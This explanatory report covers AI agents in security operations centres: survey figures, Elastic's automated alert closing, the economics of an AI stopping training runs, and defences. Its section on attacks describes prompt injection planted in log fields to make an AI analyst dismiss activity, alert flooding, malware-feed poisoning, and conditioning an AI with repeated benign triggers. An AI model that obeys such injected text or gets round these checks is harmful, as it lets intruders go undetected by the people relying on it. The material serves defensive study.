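The NCSC's guidance suggests experimenting with agents during office hours first, then extending the experiments to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That is prudent, but an AI that can act alone would help most on nights and weekends, as the Hugging Face intrusion suggests. A centre could start by letting the AI take a few narrow actions overnight, such as suspending a session until someone on call responds.

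Many centres still lack set procedures for using AI, even for the simpler uses. SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), based on 444 responses, found that 79% of centres use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility gap comes down to staffing* describes such a workflow as having structure, governance and consistent validation. In centres without one, individual analysts decide when to use AI and how to check its output.

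*State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports lower use in a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI triage agents. In that survey, 40% run AI in their centre and 56% are testing or considering it. The SANS question probably covers older machine learning tools that many products have included for years, which could explain its higher figure. Among teams in the Prophet survey that had built their own AI tools, 46% had scrapped or replaced them, a finding that favours the company's ready-made product. Letting an AI tool act alone goes much further than using one, so both surveys' figures for use are upper limits on the share of centres that allow it.

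### Elastic's account of its own team

Elastic has published the most detailed account of a working centre moving from making recommendations to closing alerts automatically. Fixed queries first close obvious false positives without a language model, and AI agents investigate the rest. Elastic says an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes under three minutes.

Elastic reported in August 2026 that verdicts from the first version of the AI had been correct only about 60% of the time. The AI attached a long summary to each case, and analysts stopped reading the summaries because checking a wrong one took longer than investigating the alert themselves.

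Elastic raised the figure to 92% without changing the model. It gave the AI more information before each decision:

- the investigation guide that engineers had written for the rule behind the alert
- staff records, including whether the user had joined in the past 90 days or would leave in the next 90
- the past 30 days of closed cases from the same rule, with the analysts' reasons and any earlier mistakes by the AI

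One agent looks for patterns in past cases, a second searches for evidence and reaches a verdict, and a third writes a short summary. If the analyst agrees, they can click a button in the team's chat application to record the reasons and close the case.

The 92% accuracy figure is the share of cases in which the AI's verdict matched the analyst's reason for closing, and analysts can see the verdict before they decide. When accuracy was 60%, analysts ignored the summaries, so their decisions were fairly independent of the AI. They now read the summaries and can agree with one click, so part of the rise may come from analysts following the AI. Elastic could measure this by hiding the verdict in a random sample of cases.

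Agreement can also be high when an AI has learned very little. Elastic gives the example of a rule that has fired 50 times, with 48 false positives. An AI that always answered "false positive" would be right 96% of the time there, but would wrongly dismiss the other two alerts. The 92% agreement figure covers all cases together, so it doesn't show how many real attacks the AI would dismiss.

Elastic has since let AI close 12% of cases on its own, after working out how accurate the AI was at each confidence level. Elastic says that in the product it sells, automatic closing is off by default and covers only false positives above a confidence level the customer chooses.

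Checking each level matters because a model's stated confidence is not a measured probability. AIDA's Strategist stated 95% confidence that an attacker was behind some harmless mail logins. A centre can take all past cases in which the AI stated at least 95% confidence and count how often analysts disagreed. If they disagreed in 5 of 500, and the centre lets the AI close 120 such cases a week, it should expect about one wrong closure a week. Mislabelling a software update may be tolerable, but missing a stolen administrator account is not, so the centre should count the two kinds of error separately.

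Once the AI starts closing these cases, the centre also stops collecting human verdicts on them, so it can no longer tell whether accuracy is falling. To find out, it would have to keep sending a random share of the cases to human analysts without showing them the AI's answer.

The security company blog Security Arsenal approves of Elastic's one-click button but advises against letting AI close alerts automatically, because it could silently dismiss a real attack. Analysts can also dismiss real attacks, especially when they are tired or have learned to trust the button. The case for requiring an analyst's approval is stronger where analysts have time to examine the evidence.

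### A wrong stop or an hour's delay

Containment can cost much more on a training cluster than in an office, where taking one machine off the network would inconvenience one person. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 processors at $3 an hour each, or $30,000 an hour in total. If the AI analyst detects one machine contacting an unfamiliar address and disconnects it, all the processors can stop, because they constantly exchange results.

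If the cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a wrong stop loses half an hour of work on average. If a person then takes an hour to clear the machine and restarting takes another half hour, the stop wastes two hours of computing, or $60,000.

The alternative is to wait an hour for a person to investigate. Let C be the cost of a wrong stop, H the extra harm an intruder would do in that hour, and p the probability that the alert is real. If it is real, the run has to stop sooner or later, so C matters only for a false alarm. Stopping at once is cheaper on average when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means:

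p > C / (C + H)

The harms in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much the answer varies.

| What the intruder is doing | Assumed harm in an hour | Probability above which stopping pays |
|---|---|---|
| Mining cryptocurrency on 40 processors | $120 | 99.8% |
| Altering data, so that an hour of training has to be repeated | $30,000 | 67% |
| Stealing keys to other clusters | $1 million | 6% |
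| Copying the weights | $100 million | 0.06% |

No single confidence threshold for acting alone suits all four cases. An AI that is 90% sure of cryptocurrency mining should wait for a person, but one that is only 10% sure of weight theft should act. Waiting can be especially harmful during weight theft because, if a compressed copy of the weights takes 83 minutes to send, nearly three-quarters of it would get out during an hour's delay.

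The formula treats each alert separately, which is a serious weakness when false alarms are common. At AIDA's error rate, a centre with 10,000 alerts a day would get about 117 false escalations. If each one stopped the same run for two hours, the run would never progress. An AI that can stop runs therefore needs a limit, such as one stop a day without a person's approval.

The AI could avoid much of the problem by blocking only the suspicious machine's internet connections, leaving its links to the other processors so that training continues. If a mistaken block costs $300 of an engineer's time, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone is stealing the keys exceeds about 0.03%. This works only if the job doesn't need the internet, which is another reason to design jobs that way. The AI can apply the block immediately and page a person to decide what to do about the run.

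### Attacks on the AI analyst

An attacker who knows that an AI can stop a run may try to trigger a stop. If a harmless connection were enough to cause a stop that costs $60,000, the attacker could sabotage the run at very little expense. More often, attackers will want the AI to overlook something.

Prompt injection is text planted in material that an AI system reads so that the system will take it as an instruction. An AI analyst is exposed to it because outsiders choose some of the text in logs, such as file names, user names in failed logins and descriptions of uploaded datasets. An attacker could use this text to claim that the security team has already approved the activity. A language model might treat the claim as true, whereas a traditional detection rule would process it only as a string of characters.

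The main defence is to limit what a deceived model can do. At Elastic, the agent that studies past cases and the one that writes the summary have no tools, so injected text can't make them run a search or change a system. An agent without tools can still reach a wrong conclusion and pass it on, so Elastic goes too far when it says this design ensures that injected content cannot override the first agent's behaviour. The agent that has tools reads both the first agent's conclusion and the current alert, where an attacker's text is most likely to appear.

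Security Arsenal recommends treating alert text as untrusted and giving agents read-only tools. If the AI is allowed to contain attacks, ordinary software should check each request against a fixed list of permitted actions before carrying it out. Closing an alert should also depend on evidence the attacker couldn't have written, such as the scheduler's record of an approved job. The NCSC's interim guidance adds that each agent should have its own identity, minimal permissions and protected logs, and that staff should be able to halt it immediately. Elastic advises companies to test their agents for prompt injection, but there seem to be no published measurements of how often injection through logs succeeds against AI analysts.

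An attacker can exploit the AI's limited capacity by setting off thousands of harmless alerts so that the important one waits in a queue. If 20 agents each take three minutes per alert, they can handle 400 an hour, and a flood of 10,000 would occupy them for 25 hours. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, processing the flood would also cost $1,100. Elastic's system is partly exposed to such floods because it repeats its analysis each time a new alert joins a case, until an analyst takes the case over.

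Elastic recommends budgets and rate limits for each agent, which limit spending but don't clear the queue of alerts. The centre has to decide what happens when the budget runs out. If the remaining alerts close automatically, an attacker who flooded the queue has succeeded. It is safer to group repeated alerts, reserve some capacity for severe ones, and treat the flood as a reason to call a person.

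Poisoning the data that detectors learn from takes longer, but its effects may last. Many malware detectors retrain regularly on a feed of newly collected files. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, tested what happens when an attacker adds files to such a feed. They altered malicious programs to look more like harmless ones while still working. In the main test, the altered files entered the training data labelled "benign".

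| | Before poisoning | Slightly altered files (2.85% poison) | Heavily altered files (6.73% poison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 94.7% | 86.0% | 93.1% |
| False-positive rate | 3.2% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| AUC | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.992 |

The slightly altered files did the most damage, even though there were fewer of them. They raised the share of malware that the detector missed from 5.3% to 14.0%. The false-positive rate fell at the same time, so analysts might have thought the detector had improved.

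AUC, which measures how well the detector ranks malware above harmless files, barely changed. But the detector's threshold for flagging a file had risen from 0.60 to 0.79, so more malware scored too low to be flagged. A centre that tracked only AUC would have missed the problem. The centre could have caught it by testing each retrained detector on a fixed set of trusted files and rejecting any version whose recall had dropped.

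The researchers also tested a filter made of three smaller detectors. One examined the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text and the libraries it uses, and the third its structure. A file could enter the training data only if all three agreed. The filter stopped 95.6% of the heavily altered files, and the structural detector alone stopped 94.2%.

The filter kept only 84.5% of the clean data, however. The paper cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. At that rate of loss, a company that received them all would have to discard or re-examine about 87,000 files daily. Dolejš and colleagues don't report how often the filter caught the slightly altered files that did the most damage, though they describe that type of change as highly detectable. The test used only 12,500 files and one round of poisoning, while a real attacker could add a little poisoned data to every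 update.

The detector's performance stayed stable when the altered files were correctly labelled "malicious", but correct labels may not protect an AI analyst that learns from past cases. An intruder could trigger the same rule every day for a month with harmless activity. Analysts would correctly close each case as a false positive, and the AI would learn that the rule almost never matters. If the intruder then triggered the rule with harmful activity, the AI would have 30 correctly closed cases supporting dismissal of the alert. Past closures can reasonably lower a case's priority, but the AI should also need evidence from the current case before closing it.
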